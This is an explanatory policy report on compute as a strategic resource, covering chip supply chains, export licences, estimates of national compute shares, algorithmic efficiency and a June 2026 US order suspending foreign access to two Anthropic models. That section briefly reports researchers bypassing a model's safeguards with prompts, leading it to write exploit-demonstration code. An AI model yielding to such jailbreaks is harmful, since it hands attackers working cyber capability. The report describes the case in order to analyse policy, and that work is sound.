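# Compute as a strategic resource: sovereignty, access agreements and foreign policy

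## What compute is and which countries have it

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Most of these chips are in the United States and belong to American companies. China has the second most, but far fewer. A government elsewhere that wants compute can buy chips, rent time on someone else's or pay to use a finished model. In each case it usually depends on a foreign company and on the government that regulates that company.

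### The basic terms

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* defines compute more broadly, as the ability to store, process and transfer data at scale, which includes ordinary web servers. Disputes between states mostly concern accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built to do the enormous number of simple calculations AI needs, many of them at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the standard example, though Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei also have their own designs. One accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and demand still exceeds supply. Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates chip numbers from customs records, company accounts and satellite images. A large share of the public figures on compute comes from it, including some that other organisations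 publish under their own names.

Operators put accelerators into servers and wire the servers together into a cluster, so thousands of chips can work on one job. A data centre is the building, or group of neighbouring buildings, that houses this hardware and gives it power and cooling.

AI compute is used for training and inference. Training produces a model by having chips process a huge body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index first published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes an example of modest size. The South Korean company SK Telecom ran between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia GPUs for about 73 days in the main phase of training its A.X K1 model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Older chips are often good enough for inference,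 but demand for compute grows with the number of users, and the World Bank thinks inference could eventually need more compute than training.

Most organisations that use AI own none of this hardware and instead rent it from cloud providers, the largest of which are called hyperscalers. Even the leading developers rent most of their compute. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

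### One chip's route to a data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in California but has no factory that could make them. It sends the designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to the annual AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026). TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. These machines use light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The factory then cuts the wafer into bare chips, called dies. Packaging joins the dies to stacks of fast memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A manufacturer such as Dell builds the packaged chips into servers, and a data-centre operator installs them.

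Several of these stages are chokepoints because so few companies can do the work that they, or the governments with authority over them, can cut off everyone else.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the full chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. It records where a supplier has its headquarters separately from where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. Neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its work is enough to show that a government controls any part of the chain, so claims to control compute need checking against territory, ownership and chip supply separately.

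### Export licences

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad, or to give someone abroad access to it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can refuse an application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. Recent policy on Nvidia's H200 chip includes the unusual condition that exports to China must not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers (Epoch AI, *AI chip components documentation*). The restrictions on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries date from 2022 (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

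US export law applies to items themselves as well as to shipments leaving the United States, so it can bind a Taiwanese factory with a customer in a third country. A chip that has left the United States stays subject to the law when its owner resells it from one foreign country to another. The foreign direct product rule can extend the law to chips that have never been in the United States. If a factory makes a chip with certain American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them, the US government can require a licence for its sale to particular buyers or destinations. All advanced chip factories use some American tools, so in practice the rule can reach nearly every advanced accelerator.

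However, legal reach over chips does not guarantee control of them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, estimates that TSMC has helped produce over three million advanced dies for Chinese firms' AI work, some of them in violation of US rules. Kazamuki Markets' *How chip export controls travel through the semiconductor supply chain* (2026) lists two other governments that set rules alongside the United States: the Netherlands, which licenses ASML's exports, and China.

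### The size of a frontier site

Accelerators differ so much in speed that simply counting them is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that led the market in 2023. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* sets out the method, which divides a chip's peak operations per second by an H100's. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it supplies to Google, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts them as 2 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is only a rough measure, since performance in practice also depends on memory and the links between chips.

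New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, is the largest site by electrical power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In November 2026 its computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee came next with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had 824. Epoch expects about 80 percent of such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three could easily be wrong.

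Epoch AI projected that New Carlisle would have 820,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026 and Colossus 2 would have 1.1 million in July. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Costs are less certain. In May, Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, cited $35 billion for New Carlisle from Epoch's database, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives $32 billion for Abilene.

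Chinese sites are far smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. That is 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Together, the two estimates imply that Colossus 2 gets roughly two and a half times as much computing capacity from each megawatt, so China is at a disadvantage in its chips as well as in the size of its sites. Alibaba's Zhangbei site is larger than Horinger, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's June series.

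### The first census of cloud compute

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map where in the world developers could rent AI chips. It listed every "cloud region" that six large providers offered as of October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, which customers choose when renting. The researchers then used the providers' websites and customer menus to record which of five Nvidia GPU types each region offered.

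They found 187 regions in 39 countries. GPUs were available in 101 of the regions, across 30 countries. China had 27 of these GPU regions, the United States 22, and the rest of the world 52. The United States led in chip quality. Eight American regions and one in the Netherlands offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training. No Chinese region did, and most Chinese regions relied on the V100, a model from 2017.

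The study used this to sort countries into three categories. "Compute North" countries host chips fit for training AI models, and "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to inference. Most of the world's countries are in the third category, "Compute Desert", because they have no public cloud AI compute. If the line between North and South runs between the V100 and its 2020 successor, the A100, the census table lists 17 places in the North (counting Hong Kong separately from China) and 13 in the South. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, is in the South alongside Switzerland, with a single region of V100s. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions but no GPUs in any of them, so it counted as a Compute Desert.

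Export controls explain the absence of H100s in China, but not why so many other countries had only old chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach American regions first because Nvidia's distribution is strongest there. They also suggest that early demand in a few places, along with economies of scale, kept later investment there.

The census records whether a type of chip is available but not how many there are, so a region with a few dozen GPUs counts the same as one with tens of thousands. Providers guard the quantities closely, and none of the ten experts interviewed would or could supply them. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably held more chips of any given type, so a proper count would likely have widened the gap. The census also left out Google's TPUs and all private clusters, such as those Meta builds for its own use. TIME rightly cautioned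 that the absence of H100s from Chinese cloud services did not mean that China had none, since smugglers were already bringing them in.

*The geography of AI compute*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), extended this method to nine providers. A later version, which the OECD now maintains, queries the providers' systems automatically and grades chips by whether they can handle training, fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) or only inference, but it still doesn't count the chips. The 2023 census is now out of date as a picture of who holds how much compute.

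### Shares of world compute

Newer estimates are attempts to measure quantity, and they differ because they count different things. The most recent, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs and production data to work out where accelerators end up. Epoch's ownership estimate assigns chips to the companies that bought them, wherever the chips are located. An older Epoch estimate adds up the clusters Epoch knew about in 2025. The World Bank's figure covers co-location centres, commercial buildings where many companies rent space for servers of every kind.

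| What the figure counts | United States | China | What it leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of AI computing power acquired since 2022 (October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | who owns or rents the chips | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of AI computing power (end of 2025) | over 70%, five companies alone | just over 5% | smuggled chips; compute that Chinese firms rent abroad | Epoch AI |
| Location of known GPU clusters, by performance (May 2025) | about 75% | 15% | most of the world's clusters | Epoch AI |
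| Co-location data-centre capacity in megawatts (June 2025) | nearly 40% | no separate figure here | whether the servers are for AI; sites that firms build for themselves | World Bank |

Policy papers often quote a different figure, that the United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power needed for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The figure opens the CNAS index, but it does not come from CNAS's own count, which excludes both countries, according to the methodology document, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). A footnote cites Epoch's 2025 cluster estimate, which gives the United States three-quarters and China 15 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the data, estimates that they cover only 10 to 20 percent of world AI supercomputer performance, but considers the split between countries broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026)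 treats the Chinese entries as a lower bound.

So the 90 percent is only a reasonable rough figure for mid-2025. The customs-based estimate leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world, nearly twice as much as the older figure implies, but it does not suggest that the American lead is shrinking. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports from the same Epoch release that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. By this account, China's share is about 18 percent by number of chips and about 10 percent by computing power, because China relies more on slower chips.

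China's 5 percent in the ownership row is almost certainly too low. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Google owned about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total near 20 million. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 8 percent, and adding the top of the range would raise it to about 12 percent.

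A data centre in one country can also be used by a company from another. The Emirati company G42 owns Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in the Emirates, but OpenAI will use it. In June, Epoch projected that it would open in December 2026 with about 250,000 H100-equivalents and reach 2 million by the start of 2028. A count by location would attribute all of this compute to the UAE, which had no cloud GPUs in the 2023 census, even though an American company will be using it.

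## What makes a resource strategic, and whether compute qualifies

Governments call many things strategic when they only mean important. The word is more useful for resources that one state can deny to another and so do it serious harm. Five conditions have to hold together:

- The resource has high military and economic value.
- It is scarce, meaning that buyers want more than producers can supply.
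- A few companies or countries control the supply.
- They can exclude others from it.
- A state that loses access has no quick substitute.

As of late 2026, compute meets these conditions well enough to count as strategic, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, define how strategic an asset is as the product of three factors: importance, externality and nationalization. An externality here is a cost or benefit to the whole country that individual companies and military services neglect because it doesn't fall on them. Nationalization is how much one nation gains or loses from the externality relative to its rivals. An asset that scores zero on any factor is therefore not strategic. Oil and chips qualify as strategic under this definition. Machine guns are essential to infantry but don't qualify, because most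 countries can easily build or buy them.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is one such externality. In the First World War the British blockade cut Germany off from Chile, which produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, an ingredient of explosives. Germany might have lost much earlier if it had not developed synthetic nitrogen. A substitute also has to arrive in time. In 1988 Avtex, the only maker of a rayon fibre used in American missiles and rockets, announced it was closing. The existing stock would have run out before the government could certify other suppliers, so officials negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open.

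By Ding and Dafoe's factors, which do not include scarcity, a plentiful good can still be strategic if a rival controls its source. They also treat strategic status as temporary, as with steel, which lost it by the 1990s once the technology had become standardised and spread.

### Testing the case for compute

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares compute with oil and steel capacity. It argues that compute is strategic because it is valuable, concentrated, controllable and scarce.

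Most of the evidence for compute's value comes from companies. According to a press report that IAPS cites, OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that chips and computing time made up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies with published breakdowns. For over a decade, models trained with more compute have also scored better on tests. IAPS expects compute to become even more valuable if AI agents let their owners use chips to do office and research work directly.

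The military half of the premise has much less support. IAPS gives wartime examples only for oil and names no military use of compute. Ding and Dafoe mention aircraft, radar and electronic warfare, but they are writing about all kinds of chips. How much compute is worth to armed forces depends on how useful AI is to them, which can't be judged from company spending.

For concentration, IAPS relies on Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that most AI supercomputing capacity is in the United States. But a state can hold most of a resource without controlling its production, and it needs some control over production to deny chips to others. The evidence of such control is strong. According to Epoch, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value. A new chip designer would find little left to buy. However, several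 of the chokepoints are outside the United States, which can use them only through the reach of its export law and the cooperation of other governments.

IAPS treats American export controls as proof that a government can exclude others from compute, though imperfectly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. That excludes compute that Chinese customers rent in other countries, which US rules generally allowed when Epoch AI published the estimate in April 2026. The controls have made compute more expensive and harder for China to get without cutting off its supply.

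Exclusion also works slowly against a state that already owns chips, because those chips keep running. Epoch's 2025 analysis of chip lifespans found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Across all notable models, it was closer to two years. This suggests that a state that lost its supplier would fall behind over a few years, whereas an army without fuel stops in weeks.

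The lack of substitutes may be the condition that compute meets most clearly, though IAPS doesn't make it a separate premise. China has spent heavily on replacing American chips and is still far from doing so. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, that figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028. Using more chips can partly make up for their lower quality. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. A country with no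 chip industry would need even longer to replace American chips.

### The chip shortage of 2026

IAPS cites as evidence of scarcity that Nvidia's flagship chip costs three times as much as it did five years earlier, after inflation. This is weak evidence, because each new flagship is also far more powerful. Epoch AI calculates that the H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as the P100 of 2016 but performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

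The rental price of the same chip over time is a better measure. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) reports that renting an H100 cost more than it had several years before, even though newer hardware normally lowers the price of older chips. CNAS concludes that chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute. In 2024 and 2025, electricity was usually the limit.

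Five American companies planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it for AI. Their suppliers weren't ready, because TSMC and the large memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for its advanced chips was about three times what the company could make. Its 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest Nvidia and Google chips, ran at around 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and near or above 100 percent by the end of the year, partly because TSMC was delaying maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre lines through 2028, as well as all the capacity of a planned Arizona factory on which construction had not begun.

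Memory is just as scarce. Some prices for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, rose by over 600 percent in 2025. The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips takes three to four times as many silicon wafers per gigabyte, so making more of it leaves less memory for other buyers. Industry analysts expected the shortage to shrink the world market for personal computers by 11 percent and for smartphones by 13 percent in 2026.

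CNAS relies a good deal on statements by executives, who have reason to overstate demand if they sell chips or raise money to buy them. The rental prices and booked factories are harder to dismiss. The shortage Epoch AI describes had not ended by November.

A government needs more than money to get chips in such a market, because buyers with long-term contracts have already reserved much of the production. CNAS notes that extra capacity is sometimes unavailable at any price. Even Google reportedly couldn't reach its 2026 production target because it had not reserved enough capacity. A small state that tries to buy late has little chance of being supplied before Google unless the supplier's government helps.

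### Better algorithms and the compute gap

The most serious objection to treating compute as strategic is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less of it. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly one-tenth of the training cost. If that continues, a state with few chips might only have to wait until the chips it has are enough to match today's models.

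Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, and that two states start with the same hardware. One waits and adds no hardware, while the other quadruples its hardware every year. After two years, the compute needed has halved three times, so the first state's old chips do 8 times as much useful work as before. The second state gets the same 8-fold gain on 16 times the hardware, so it can do 128 times as much useful work as before.

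| | Fixed hardware | Hardware quadrupling yearly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1-fold |
| After one year | 2.8 | 11.3 | 4-fold |
| After two years | 8 | 128 | 16-fold |

These rates are illustrative, but the relative gap between the two states depends only on their hardware, because algorithmic progress multiplies both totals equally, whatever its speed.

Estimates of the real rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. A 2024 study estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which equals a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between 2- and 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress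 Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the rate might be higher still. At 10-fold a year, the state with fixed hardware would gain 100-fold in two years, but the gap would still be 16-fold.

The hardware rate affects the gap. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, which would produce a 25-fold gap in two years. But the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, which would produce a gap of about 6-fold. The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the total because they have taken a larger share of it, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains why they can't do that indefinitely. The lower rate is probably better for comparing countries.

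The example also assumes that both states have the same methods, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) doubt in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the one it replaced. The saving was 6-fold in very small training runs and 26-fold in runs thirty times larger. A state with little hardware might therefore gain less than 8-fold, although these runs were many orders of magnitude smaller than a frontier model's.

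Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers approach a leader's capability with less compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the original model's capability with 3 percent of the original's training compute. But followers that rely on distillation stay behind, because they need a leader's model to copy.

### Whether the gap matters

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, accept that the gap in compute will widen but argue that it will matter less over time, because each further increase in compute improves a model by a smaller amount. They measure improvement by the fall in loss, the error a model makes when predicting text. Loss follows the formula L = A × C^(−α) + L₀, where C is compute adjusted for better methods, A is a constant and L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes.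 With their α of 0.155, doubling compute removes only about a tenth of the remaining removable error.

The formula gives very different results from the table for the two states in the example. If the removable error starts at 1, after two years it is 0.72 for the state with fixed hardware and 0.47 for the other, a difference of 0.25. The difference peaks at about 0.30 just before the fourth year and shrinks to 0.18 by the tenth, when one state has a million times as much hardware as the other.

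Gundlach and colleagues have mixed evidence for such convergence. Among models sold at the same low price, the best have come closer to the best models overall. Among models of the same size, a rough stand-in for equal training compute, the gap has stayed constant or grown, and they call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the formula holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data made by other models, since these can acquire skills that human text doesn't contain. The leading models are now of this kind. Since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, so the leaders can evidently still make good use of more compute.

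The objection is right that last year's capability becomes cheap, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Running models also gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues use a ninefold yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance, the slowest of the published estimates they drew on.

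Many state uses of AI do not require the most capable models. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a ceiling, above which a better model adds almost nothing. Models that read handwritten digits reached it in the early 2000s. Translating official documents, sorting tax returns and answering routine questions from the public probably have ceilings too, and a state that needs AI only for these tasks would lose little by being a year or two behind.

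A state can't rely on an older model where the result depends on beating someone else. Pilz and colleagues call this zero-sum competition, where a small advantage can decide the outcome, and their examples include financial trading and lawsuits. Espionage and much of warfare also fit the description. In cyber defence, a state with last year's model has to find the flaws in its own software before an attacker with this year's model does.

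The quantity of compute is a separate problem. A single answer from an older model may cost almost nothing, but a health service or school system needs millions of answers a day. RAND similarly argues that China can gather enough chips for a few competitive models, but that its limited total supply restricts how many it can train at once and how widely it can deploy them.

IAPS answers the objection by arguing that developers use every saving to train larger models and serve more customers, so they never have enough compute. CNAS likewise finds that efficiency gains have not reduced total demand. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued that American controls were pushing Chinese companies towards methods that need less compute, and that this would make China stronger once it had its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, governments would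 put tariffs on imported chips and companies would sell the ones they had. That is a good answer to Villasenor, but it doesn't show how much a state loses by having less compute.

### Talent, data and electricity

Some critics see compute as just one input among several, and they are right that the others matter. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a large cluster doesn't guarantee a powerful model, since training one also takes skilled engineers. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. IAPS's comparison of compute bills with salaries doesn't refute the critics, because it shows only which input costs more, and a few researchers could be indispensable while making up a small part of the budget.

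Importance is only one of the conditions that make a resource strategic. Data and know-how are harder to withhold than chips, because people can copy data and engineers can change employers or countries. No company has a position in either that compares with ASML's in lithography. A government can have good reasons to train engineers even if no foreign state could cut off its supply of them.

Electricity is a closer rival. It was the main limit on new data centres until 2025, and Microsoft still named it as its chief concern late that year. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis warns that a country unable to deliver power at gigawatt scale will lose ground however many chips it has. But most states can generate more power at home if they have the money and the time, whereas none can build its own TSMC in a few years. A power shortage therefore slows a state down without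 giving a foreign supplier as much leverage over it as a chip shortage would. Power shortages also give countries with spare electricity something to offer in exchange for chips.

### If chips become plentiful

The shortage may not last. Chipmakers have overbuilt before. After the pandemic, customers who feared running out placed the same order with several suppliers, and the manufacturers that expanded to meet this demand ended up with idle factories and heavy losses. Such cycles have reduced the memory industry from over 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. Wei has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether demand for AI is real. In April 2026 TSMC expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could continue until 2030. Rostoum worries more about a shortfall than a bubble.

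A glut would lower prices and let late buyers in, but the same few companies would still make the chips and the same governments would still license them. The main change would be that suppliers lose more revenue when they refuse a sale. During the shortage they lose little. When sales of the H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved its reserved capacity at TSMC to newer chips that American companies had already ordered. With factories half empty, it would have lost the revenue. Ding and Dafoe describe the same trade-off for chipmaking equipment, where American export controls could send Chinese customers to European and Japanese competitors. A threat to withhold chips is therefore most believable while they are scarce, and a dependent state that can wait for a glut would probably get better terms.

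## Owning chips, renting compute and using a hosted model

A ministry can get the same answer from its own chips, from rented ones or from a hosted model, which runs on machines owned by its developer or a cloud company. If a supplier cuts the ministry off, it keeps the chips in the state's own data centre but loses any rented compute or hosted models that the supplier provided.

### What an owner keeps

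A supplier state can refuse licences for further chips, but it has no ordinary way to take back those already running in another country. It can still cut off the replacement parts and software updates they will need later. Accelerators fail, as do the memory, network cards and cooling pumps around them, and an owner can strip broken servers for parts only for a while. Drivers and programming libraries keep working without updates, but security flaws found later go unfixed, and new models may need newer versions.

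Suppose a state owns 10,000 accelerators, can no longer get chips or parts, and 5 percent of its chips fail permanently each year. After four years, about 8,100 still work. If 10 percent fail each year, about 6,600 still work. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for quarterly chip sales, it grows 39-fold over the same four years, and the state's share falls to about 2 percent of its original level. Even with no failures, the share would fall to 2.6 percent of that level.

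The state therefore falls behind mainly because others keep buying chips. Most of its own chips can still do what they did before the cut-off, so a tax office or hospital that relied on them would have years to adjust.

### What a tenant keeps

A provider of rented compute can close a tenant's account within minutes, and a notice period in the contract is little help if the provider's government has ordered the closure. The tenant keeps its data, its code and any models it has trained if it stored copies elsewhere. It can look for another provider, but one with spare chips may be hard to find in the shortage of 2026, and a second American provider might be under the same order.

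US export law has traditionally been weaker over remote use than over chips. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS took the position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreigner who uses cloud software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, has not received an export. The same gap helped Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to close the gap, but the bill was still pending in June. The US can also use sanctions law to forbid American companies to serve particular customers at all.

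### What the user of a hosted model keeps

The user of a hosted model has an account, its own data and any answers it has saved, but no copy of the model. The developer can withdraw or change the model, and so can any government with authority over the developer. Until June 2026, the risk of a government doing so was mostly theoretical.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to find and fix software flaws.

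At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

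The order covered foreign citizens wherever they were, including a French citizen in Chicago, but not Americans abroad, so blocking foreign countries would not have satisfied it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Within hours it disabled both models for everyone, though its other models kept working. Customers who used the two models through the big cloud platforms also lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, so buying through another company gave no protection.

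The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, described this as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Both sides had an interest in their version. If Anthropic's tests are right, though, foreign attackers could still get everything described in the Amazon report elsewhere after the order.

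On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could vet a short list of users but not the general public. Foreign defenders still had no access. Shin (2026) reports in *US export controls on Mythos* that these included South Korean agencies and companies that had only just joined Glasswing.

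Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic said it was still working out access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international partners with the government. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and a share of its compute for testing.

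A customer of a hosted model also can't count on keeping the version it started with. Fable 5 was slightly different when it came back, because Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. It worked in over 99 percent of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then went to the older Opus 4.8.

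### Why the order was new in law

BIS can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it, with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The government doesn't normally publish these letters or invite comment before sending them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used them fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never with anything like the breadth of the Anthropic directive. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the directive the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

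It matters what exactly the government was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, works through the possibilities:

- **The weights**, the parameters that make up the model, fit export law most easily because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on them would stop the company's foreign employees from working on the model and leave its foreign customers alone.
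- **Dangerous outputs**, such as working attack code, arguably count as controlled technology too. To justify a ban on all foreign use, however, the government would have to show that the safeguards don't reliably stop them.
- **Any use of the running model** is the broadest reading, and the hardest to square with the position that remote use of software isn't an export.

According to Mayer Brown, the letter took the broadest reading. It cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule concerns named countries, so it is an odd basis for a licence requirement covering every foreigner.

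An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Anthropic, the company with the most at stake, chose to cooperate with the government instead of going to court. It therefore never tested the legal theory behind the directive, and another administration could use that theory again.

### How allied governments reacted

The European Commission said that measures of this kind should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be at fault if they failed to diversify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France was more critical, calling the order a "strictly nationalist"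 reaction in remarks quoted by Newsday, though he thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI. The South Korean government began preparing countermeasures, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*.

Most of the talk of being "unplugged" came from politicians outside government. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected reactions from seven European politicians, of whom only Benjamin Haddad, France's minister delegate for Europe, was then in office.

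France cited the withdrawal when it announced that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. But Euronews (2026) found that European governments were far from agreeing on how much to reduce their dependence or how much to spend on reducing it. At the G7 summit that week, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected progress within weeks. At least some of the governments that complained loudest about dependence were therefore also asking for better terms of access to American technology.

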